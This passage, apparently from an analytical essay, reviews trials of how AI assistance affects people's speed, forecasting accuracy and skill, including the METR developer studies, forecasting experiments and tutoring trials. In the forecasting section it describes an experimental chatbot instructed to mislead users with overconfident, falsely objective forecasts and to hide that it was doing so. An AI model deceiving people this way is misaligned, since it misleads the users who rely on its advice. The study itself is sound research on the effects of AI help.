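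It is less clear why the developers failed to notice. Some of them found the work less effortful with AI, which may have made the time seem shorter. Their mistake is a problem for amplification because much of the case for it comes from people who feel that AI has made them better at their work. These developers were skilled and misjudged something as simple as time, on tasks they understood thoroughly. They would probably find it even harder to tell whether AI had improved their judgment.

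The 19 per cent figure is out of date because it describes tools from the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models could speed up the same developers, and that AI might already help people who were new to a project. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, examines how far the result applied to other developers even then. One trial can't show how much the effect would vary from trial to trial, so the reanalysis borrows typical amounts of variation from collections of medical and economic trials. On those assumptions, the average effect across similar trials could be anywhere from 55 per cent less time to 193 per cent more, and the probability that it was a slowdown is between 71 and 79 per cent. The estimate for METR's own 16 developers barely changes. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the borrowed figures, so the reanalysis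 is a good reason not to generalise from the trial, but it is little evidence that AI was helping other developers.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

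Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. If AI slowed people in the first trial because they knew their large, mature projects so well, it should have helped the new developers more, whose projects included smaller and younger ones. The estimates show the opposite, but the intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance.

METR itself considers these figures unreliable as estimates of the true effect and thinks they are probably too low. A hypothetical example shows how the figures can be too low even when the coin flips are fair. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts five of them to 54 minutes and the other five to 24, so the average falls from 60 minutes to 39, a saving of 35 per cent.

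Now suppose the developer holds back three of the tasks on which AI helps most, because they might be assigned to do those by hand. Of the seven that remain, five take 54 minutes with AI and two take 24, which averages about 45 minutes. The measured saving would be 24 per cent, because random assignment balances only the tasks that the developer submits and can't correct for those held back.

Refusals to take part add to the error. If AI cuts every task to 24 minutes for a colleague who declines to join the trial, the true saving across the two of them is 47.5 per cent, but the trial's estimate is still 24 per cent.

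Both things happened in METR's trial. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they were withholding some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, saying "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed". Some also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that are going slowly, the average time without AI is based mostly on quick tasks, and AI again looks less useful than it is.

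It is harder to tell in which direction other problems biased the results. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and then had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some of the developers who stayed away may have done so because of the lower pay.

Withholding tasks lowers the estimate only if developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. TFD (2026), an outside analyst, examined this using METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, separating out the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. AI sped those up by 12 per cent and the rest by 5 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. So developers seem to have been right about which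 tasks AI would speed up more, though they were much too optimistic about the size of the speedup.

TFD also estimated a 25 per cent speed-up for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the sample, and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most, TFD estimated a rough overall speed-up of 20 per cent. TFD gives no margins of error for these figures and deliberately uses assumptions that favour large speed-ups. The figures suggest that selection could plausibly reduce the measured gain to 6 per cent when the real gain is about 20 per cent. The real gain could be larger still if AI's effect on the missing work was unlike anything in the sample.

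METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The combined evidence seems to me to support a speedup, though its size remains open.

Uplift measured in people who have used AI for years can instead be inflated by their loss of skill at working without it. *Cyborg evals* argues that almost all software engineers now depend on AI so heavily that they would be much slower without it than engineers were before it existed. Suppose a task took eight hours by hand in 2024 and now takes 20 because people are out of practice. Finishing it in six hours with AI saves 25 per cent against the old baseline and 70 per cent against the new one, though the AI is equally good in both cases. A trial that measures unaided work only once can't separate the lost ability from the AI's contribution.

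### A fixed task with two models

One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from 30 November, all participants tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and a faster script lets researchers run more experiments in the same time. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

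This task is closer to alignment research than fixing bugs is, since participants had to decide which improvements to try and when to give up on one. It also has a clear score. But METR describes the study as a pilot and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main research.

The 1.8 figure compares people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6, so it does not measure uplift over unaided work. In the notation of the four tests, it compares two values of T and involves neither H, the person's score alone, nor A, the AI's score alone. If Opus 4.6 had made people twice as fast as they would have been alone, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as alone. If Opus 4.6 had reduced their speed by a fifth, the figure with Fable 5 would be about 1.4.

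For the same reason, the ratio does not measure how much the people contributed. They might have steered the AI skilfully for eight hours, or they might have set it going and accepted most of what came back. The second is a serious possibility for this kind of task, because *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists open-ended optimisation of a defined metric among the things AI can already do, and a script's running time is such a metric. Counting only active human hours may also favour a model that can do more while the person is away. That saves the person time, but it could be by moving more of the thinking to the AI.

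Running each model on the script by itself would separate these cases. These runs need no volunteers and would make the complementarity test feasible. The test's formula is T − max(H, A), which reduces to T − A when the AI alone does better than the person alone. In that case, nobody has to work without AI. If Fable 5 by itself made the script as fast as people with Fable 5 did, the people would have added nothing to the score, however much faster they had become.

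Measuring uplift, by contrast, still requires some figure for unaided work. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating once how long each of a fixed set of tasks takes without AI, then timing people on those tasks with every new AI. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which would have taken an estimated 80 hours without AI in 2022. With 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, a round would cost around 10,000 dollars, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research. This would avoid both the refusals and the decline in people's unaided speed, but any error in the estimates would distort the measured uplift. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours in 2022, the measured uplift for that task would be twice the true figure.

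### Faster work and better work

A speed-up can also mislead when AI changes which tasks people do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift: on the tasks people did before they had AI, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. For example, a researcher might spend 20 hours a week on an important analysis that AI doesn't speed up, and four hours using AI to make charts that would take 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 60 hours, so the researcher seems 2.5 times as fast. But if nobody needs the charts, and the researcher would otherwise have spent all 24 hours on the analysis, the valuable work has fallen by a sixth.

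People seem to notice some of this difference themselves. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could inspect had overstated the gain. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different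 work, so the two results don't contradict each other, but it is a reason to treat the recollection with caution. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well have been keener on AI than those who didn't.

Individual speed does not translate directly into faster progress for a whole organisation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the relationship between the two.

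Quality is harder to measure than speed, even in programming. AI agents wrote code that passed the automatic tests in a benchmark of real software problems, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of it, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. METR's trials with developers avoid part of this problem, because the logged time included fixing whatever a reviewer objected to. In the follow-up, though, some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they added, depended on whether they could use AI. If so, the times with and without AI are for somewhat different products.

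None of these trials measures how well people choose what to work on. METR's developers listed their tasks before randomization so that AI could not change the list. This made the measurement of speed much cleaner but removed the choice of problem from the experiment. The November pilot gave everyone the same problem. People still used judgment within each task, but the trials recorded only how long the work took or how fast the script became.

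Owen and Bye tested something closer to research judgment, though with AI working alone. They asked frontier models to find a new training method that would match an improvement from a recent paper the models had never seen. In that paper's method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved at most 15 per cent of the paper's gain. The test covered only one target, and models improve within months. Still, the result suggests that in October 2026 AI was much weaker at finding a good approach than at improving a number someone had already chosen, which leaves room for a person to contribute.

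The same design could test people. Researchers could give some participants an AI, have others work alone, and run the AI by itself, then measure how much of the unseen paper's gain each achieved. The paper would serve as a partial answer key for a kind of judgment that usually has none, though the scoring would also need to credit different methods that work equally well. The hardest part might be finding participants who know enough to attempt the problem but haven't read the paper.

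## Experiments with AI help in forecasting

Forecasts can be checked against a known outcome, which is usually not possible for research judgments. When someone estimates the chance that a law will pass by June, neither they nor an AI can look up the answer, but it will be known in June. Until then, the forecaster has to find the relevant evidence, decide how much it counts and say how sure they are, much as a researcher does when deciding what a result shows. Forecasting leaves out one part of research judgment, choosing the questions, because the organisers do that.

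### How to score a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fₙ − oₙ)²

A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Because the error is squared, exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

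*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on AI help. Participants forecast quantities, so the researchers measured the distance between each forecast and the outcome. To compare errors in different units, such as migrants and stock-index points, they divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. For example, if 10,000 migrants arrive and the control group's errors have a standard deviation of 6,000, a forecast of 13,000 scores 3,000 / 6,000 = 0.5. The researchers also limited extreme errors. They had planned to do this fully only for the control group, but did it for everyone because a few absurd answers made the groups differ up to a thousandfold on some questions.

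### One model with two sets of instructions

In November 2023 Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 1,152 people online. They excluded those who failed an attention check or never used their chatbot, which left 991. Participants forecast six quantities that would become known at the end of December. After one required exchange with their chatbot, they could consult it as much as they liked.

Each person was randomly assigned one of three chatbots. Two of them ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. They had no internet access, and their training data ended in April 2023. The good assistant's instructions were based on the habits of superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. It was told to start from how often similar things had happened, adjust for current circumstances and give a range. The bad assistant was told to ignore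 past frequencies, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and present the result as objective expertise. The control group got DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model that was told not to forecast.

The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24 per cent lower) and 0.64 with the bad one (28 per cent lower). The difference between the two assistants could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The table shows people's errors alongside the forecasts the two assistants gave when the researchers asked them directly.

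| Question | Good assistant's own forecast | Bad assistant's own forecast | Error, control group | Error with good assistant | Error with bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
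| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The Bitcoin question distorts the averages. It asked about the hash rate, which measures the network's computing power and runs to hundreds of millions in the unit the question used. Many participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead, which was in the tens of thousands of dollars. Users of the bad assistant gave answers of that size at most half as often.

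Without this question, the average errors are 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the bad one. The assistants then reduce error by 41 and 29 per cent, and the good assistant is significantly better. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data and want others to replicate it. It is still probably the better guide, because confusing two Bitcoin statistics is weak evidence of how well someone forecasts.

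They also tested whether less skilled forecasters gained more, as less experienced programmers did in some of the field experiments. They found practically no difference, but the test was weak because their ranking of skill barely distinguished good forecasters from the rest. They ranked people on three quick probability questions and on how well they guessed other participants' answers. In the control group, the higher-ranked half was not significantly more accurate on the main questions than the lower-ranked half (a difference of 0.06, p = 0.23).

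Finally, Schoenegger and colleagues compared the groups' median forecasts to see whether AI help made crowds less accurate. A pooled forecast usually beats most of the individuals in it because their errors partly cancel, but this works less well if everyone has consulted the same chatbot. With all six questions included, the bad assistant's group had the lowest error, at 0.41, against 0.52 with the good assistant and 0.55 in the control group. Without the Bitcoin question, that group had the highest error, at 0.28, against 0.11 and 0.15. They drew no firm conclusion, though the good assistant did not make the crowd less accurate in either analysis. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites other work in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate.

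### Why the bad assistant helped

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a forecast in numbers with a capable model may have made people deliberate more. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that their experiment does not isolate the mechanism. The results for single questions do rule out some explanations.

Extra effort may have contributed to these results, but what the assistants told people must have mattered too. Extra effort should help on every question, and about equally with either assistant. But the good assistant halved the error on the migrants question, while the bad one made hardly any difference there. On the rouble question, people with the bad assistant did worse than the control group.

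Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. Participants clearly didn't just copy the assistants' forecasts. The good assistant's forecasts were closer to the truth on all six questions, yet its users were more accurate on only three, and the bad assistant's users did better on the other three. The good assistant's users did better on migrants, AI papers and the rouble, the three questions where the bad assistant's error was largest. A split this neat would arise by chance only one time in 20. Six questions are not many, but the assistants' forecasts do seem to have influenced participants' estimates.

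A wrong forecast can also be informative. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day may be out by a factor of 100, so a forecast 46 per cent too high would be a great improvement. Both assistants ran on the same model, and even the bad assistant's forecasts were all within a factor of six of the truth. Most of the bad assistant's advantage came from having fewer answers at the limit set for extreme errors, according to an appendix to the experiment.

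The medians fit this explanation. With Bitcoin excluded, the bad assistant cut the average error from 0.67 to 0.47 but raised the median error from 0.15 to 0.28. It helped people who would otherwise have guessed wildly, but it made the typical forecast less accurate. The good assistant lowered the median error only from 0.15 to 0.11, so most of its benefit also came from preventing large errors.

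The remaining problem is that the control group also used AI. Schoenegger and colleagues wanted everyone to engage with a chatbot so that the groups would put in similar effort. They concede that their data can't rule out that AI help is worse than none, though they think this unlikely. The 24 to 28 per cent therefore compares two kinds of AI help, as METR's pilot with two Anthropic models did. If the control group's model, DaVinci-003, gave people false figures, the uplift over unaided forecasting is smaller than it looks. The published averages can't settle complementarity either, because they give the assistants' errors as percentages and the participants' in standard deviations.

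The assistants probably gave people a rough idea of how large the answers to unfamiliar questions should be. This help is real, but researchers working in their own field seldom need it and have more to lose from a confident wrong figure. The bad assistant was instructed to mislead people and hide it, yet its users still scored better on average than the control group, so anyone who judged it by their results would have kept using it.

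### AI against the best human forecasters

AI models in 2023 were poor forecasters on their own. In a tournament that year, GPT-4 did not significantly beat random guessing. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems on questions about future events.

By July 2026 several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute runs the benchmark, which draws some questions from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In early results, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the data questions, where looking things up helps a lot. A system from Cassi AI also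 ranked above them on the market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

The superforecaster data in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving AI systems against a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round of human forecasting for autumn 2026.

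Dominus (2026), writing on a forecasting forum, raises another problem, which is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions. By August, 442 of the forecasters it had tested had scored worse than that price, and none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Two forecasters who stay near the price will get similar scores even if one has better judgment, so similar scores on these questions are weak evidence that their judgment is equally good.

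Live tournaments avoid the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives new questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI bots, but hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It then pools the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed by 20 points per question. In spring 2026, it trailed by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with an interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the next tournament. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant.

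Individual professionals stayed ahead of the bots for longer than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

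AI may not match human forecasters on the questions researchers face. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least equal to top human forecasters on traditional questions but lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge. An example is forecasting how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Much of research judgment requires conditional forecasts, since choosing between two training methods means predicting what would happen with each. Researchers can then check only the prediction for a method that someone actually tries.

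### Whether a person improves on the AI's forecast

Most people are not professional forecasters, so AI alone will now often beat them, which makes it harder for a person and an AI together to do better than either alone. Schoenegger and colleagues foresaw this and compared forecasting to chess, where a human partner could improve a computer's play from about 1994 to 2004, before computers became much stronger than people.

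Adding a weaker forecaster's prediction to a stronger one's can improve accuracy if their errors differ enough. Suppose the AI's typical error is 1 and the person's is 2. If the errors are unrelated, a simple average of the two forecasts has a typical error of about 1.12, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI 80 per cent of the weight lowers this to 0.89. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the person is zero. In general, the person's forecast should get positive weight only when the correlation is below the AI's typical error divided by the person's.

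Earlier results on combining forecasts were fairly encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews two of them. Abels and Lenaerts found in 2025 that mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and AI models beat groups of only people or only models. In a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and others, AI forecasts became 17 to 28 per cent more accurate when the models saw the median human forecast.

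In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors compare pairs of projects from a set of 30 live Kickstarter projects and predict which would raise more money. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79 per cent of pairs correctly, while the best human forecaster managed roughly 60 per cent. No combination of human and AI forecasts beat the best model. However, the forecasts were made separately and then combined, and people might have added more if they had been able to question the model's reasoning.

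People who do consult an AI face a further difficulty when they don't know how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when someone who knows their own accuracy, but not the AI's, can use its forecasts and be sure to gain on average. In their basic model the condition is

γ < δ × *v*

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and *v* is the share of variance in the person's own forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and *v* is 0.2, γ must stay below 0.1. For a worse forecaster, with *v* at 0.6, the limit rises to 0.3. Good forecasters therefore have less room to take advice safely.

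The condition is much easier to meet once the AI's track record is known, because then nearly any new information in its forecasts can help. Forecasters can build such a record within months. A researcher who asks an AI alignment questions that nobody can check never gets a track record, and so has to rely on the stricter condition.

Byun and Wilder also measured how closely the errors of people and OpenAI's models correlate in practice. The correlation was 0.22 when both predicted the results of 43 social science experiments. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench questions, but that figure deserves little weight because the human forecasts in that data have a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from answering 50 per cent every time. Asking the model for contrarian reasoning changed the correlation on the social science experiments to −0.34, and using its forecasts then reduced the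 error by about 6 per cent compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. None of the other prompts they tried made the correlation negative on either set of questions.

The only recent results on people working directly with current AI come from a small pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026). Participants in teams of three made individual forecasts on live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Ming then grouped the participants who had AI by how they used it. The table multiplies Brier scores by 100, so always answering 50 per cent would score 25.

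| Forecaster | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 3.5 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |

The nine people who reasoned with the AI got the result that proponents of cyborgism hope for. But all 42 people who had the AI averaged about 13.6, which was only slightly better than people without it (some uplift) and far worse than the AI alone (no complementarity).

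The differences between styles are harder to trust. Ming did not assign the styles, and the successful nine also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning tests, so they might have done well whatever their method. The nine worked in teams, so they may amount to only a few independent cases. Some of the figures are also odd. The four models scored between 4.6 and 7.1 by themselves, so people who really adopted their answers should have scored about the same, but they scored 10.4.

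In a side experiment, Ming gave 30 other people a small model that asked questions and withheld answers. Those who would otherwise have copied them scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI. That fits the evidence from 2023 that much of the benefit came from seeing a number. It also suggests that questions alone helped them little, although a stronger model might ask better ones.

No one appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment with models from 2026. Ming is preparing a larger study that will assign participants styles of use where feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute's new round will update the scores of superforecasters, but it won't measure how well they forecast when working with the AI systems that now match them.

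## Experiments that take the AI away

The programming and forecasting experiments measured people while they could consult an AI. To measure the ability people retain, researchers have to take the AI away. One group practises with AI and another without it, and then both take the same test unaided.

AI users might score lower on that test because they learned less or because they lost skill they already had. Suppose everyone starts at 60 out of 100, people who practise alone reach 70, and people who practise with AI reach 65. The AI users have learned half as much but lost nothing. If the two groups had instead ended at 60 and 55, the gap would still be five points, but the AI users would have lost skill, which researchers call deskilling. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they test people only at the end. Missed learning is mainly a risk for newcomers to alignment research, while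 deskilling is a risk for people who are already good at it.

### Fractions and reading questions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of this kind with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. For the first 12 problems, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Liu and colleagues had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

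On the last three problems, the people who had practised with AI solved 57 per cent and the control group solved 73 per cent. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

The researchers' exclusion rules probably exaggerated that gap. They dropped people who failed an attention check and, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions, anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. These rules removed 41 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, where someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The AI group therefore had more weak participants left for the final problems. At the control group's rate of exclusion, it would have lost about 42 more people. If those 42 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group averaged 74 per cent, so the flaw could in principle explain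 the whole difference.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second trial with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded people based only on those results and an attention check. This removed 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed worked answers to the easy problems and disappeared at the same point as the AI. The third trial followed a similar plan with reading questions from practice papers for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

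| Trial | Solved after practice with AI | Solved after practice without AI | Skipped after practice with AI | Skipped after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second trial gives the better estimate of the effect on fractions. Its gap of six percentage points over three problems is about a fifth of a problem per person, and the difference in skipping could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The claim that AI makes people give up sooner therefore depends mostly on the reading trial, where skipping accounts for about half of the gap. The AI group also did worse on the questions they attempted, getting roughly 83 per cent right compared with 90 per cent in the control group.

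Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen an AI finish a task in seconds, doing it unaided feels like more effort than it used to. Annoyance might also explain the result, since the AI group had just lost a tool that did the work for them, whereas the control group in the second trial had lost only answers they had already seen. Neither group had money at stake. The test also came within minutes, so it's unknown whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

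### Why asking for answers may not be the cause

At the end of the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61 per cent who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about as many as the control group.

The participants chose how to use the AI, so the finding doesn't establish that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe. Liu and colleagues warn that it is not necessarily causal. For example, the remaining 12 per cent of the AI group, who said they hadn't used the assistant, practised unaided as the control group did, yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems against the control group's 77. Ignoring the AI can't have caused that difference, because the control group had no AI either. These people were probably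 better at fractions to begin with, or more willing to make an effort, and the people who asked for answers may have been weaker or less willing. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems, but such a short test would miss many differences in skill and motivation.

The same difficulty affects the best-known trial with programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) and done partly at Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two short tasks in Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could consult a GPT-4o assistant that could write full solutions to both tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.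 METR later had a similar problem with developers who refused to work without AI.

AI saved little or no time. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, the AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group 25, a difference that could be due to chance. On the quiz, the AI group averaged around 50 per cent and the control group 65. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and the control group did better at every level of experience. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

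Shen and Tamkin then watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
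| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Shen and Tamkin's recommendation to stay mentally engaged is sensible, but these groups are tiny and their members chose their own methods. Even taken at face value, the table is only mildly encouraging. The seven people who asked the AI about concepts scored the same as the average person without AI, who had documentation and web search. Asking for explanations seems to have done them no harm, but they didn't learn more than they would have from those resources. Only the two people at the top of the table did clearly better than the no-AI average.

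The participants were also told to finish as fast as they could. Someone who expects to use a library for the next year has more reason to learn it than they did.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning the kind of help people get. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in high-school mathematics. Pupils who practised with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48 per cent higher grades in practice but 17 per cent lower grades on a later exam without AI, according to Yao's (2026) summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Pupils who had a guarded tutor that gave hints also got higher practice grades, but their exam grades did not fall in the same way. Because the researchers assigned the tutors, this is much better evidence that the form of help matters than the results for hint-seekers in Liu's trial.

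The practice grades would have misled pupils about their own progress. With the standard interface, their marks rose by nearly half while they learned less, and they would only have found out in the exam. Researchers don't usually take an exam, so they may not notice if the same thing happens to them.

Two tutoring trials from 2026 seem to point in opposite directions. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature for about half of their lessons over eight weeks. Teachers set the aims and the opening questions, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and a class discussion followed. The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the other classes on a test written and run by an outside firm. That would take a pupil from the middle of the class to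 about the 60th percentile, though the interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. Barshay reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026) that 15 of 30 professors, picked at random, added an AI assistant to their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses, their grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

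It is hard to see how students' use of the assistant could have caused the whole effect. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that, by the study's own figures, only about 15 per cent of the students who had access ever used the assistant. Around 40 per cent of those used it just once. To produce the whole effect, users would have had to lose an average of roughly 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to put an average student below 99 per cent of the class. The presence of the assistant might have changed how professors taught, or how much attention students paid to the course website, where recorded participation fell sharply. Chance differences between professors could also explain the result, since there were so few of them. Final grades are also a poor measure of unaided skill, since students in both groups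 could have used other AI tools for their coursework.

The Maryland trial therefore provides little evidence about how practice with AI affects people. The Sierra Leone trial does test this, since 69 per cent of pupils in the AI classes used Gemini for at least 12 hours and only 5 per cent of conversations were mainly attempts to get answers. But Google was testing its own product, and the result reflects a package of AI, new lessons, pair work and teacher guidance in a country where qualified teachers are scarce.

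*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a larger trial with a better test. Teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, and the tools improved results in supervised, in-person exams among 7,200 students over three semesters. Together with the Sierra Leone study, this is fairly good evidence that people can learn more with AI than without it when a teacher arranges how they use it.

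An alignment researcher has no teacher to do that, and a tool that withholds answers is easy to ignore. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, set to coach rather than answer, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils seldom used it, and their small gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without the AI. A researcher with a deadline can open another AI that gives answers, and would probably be no more patient with a coaching tool than the pupils were.

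### Learning from stronger players

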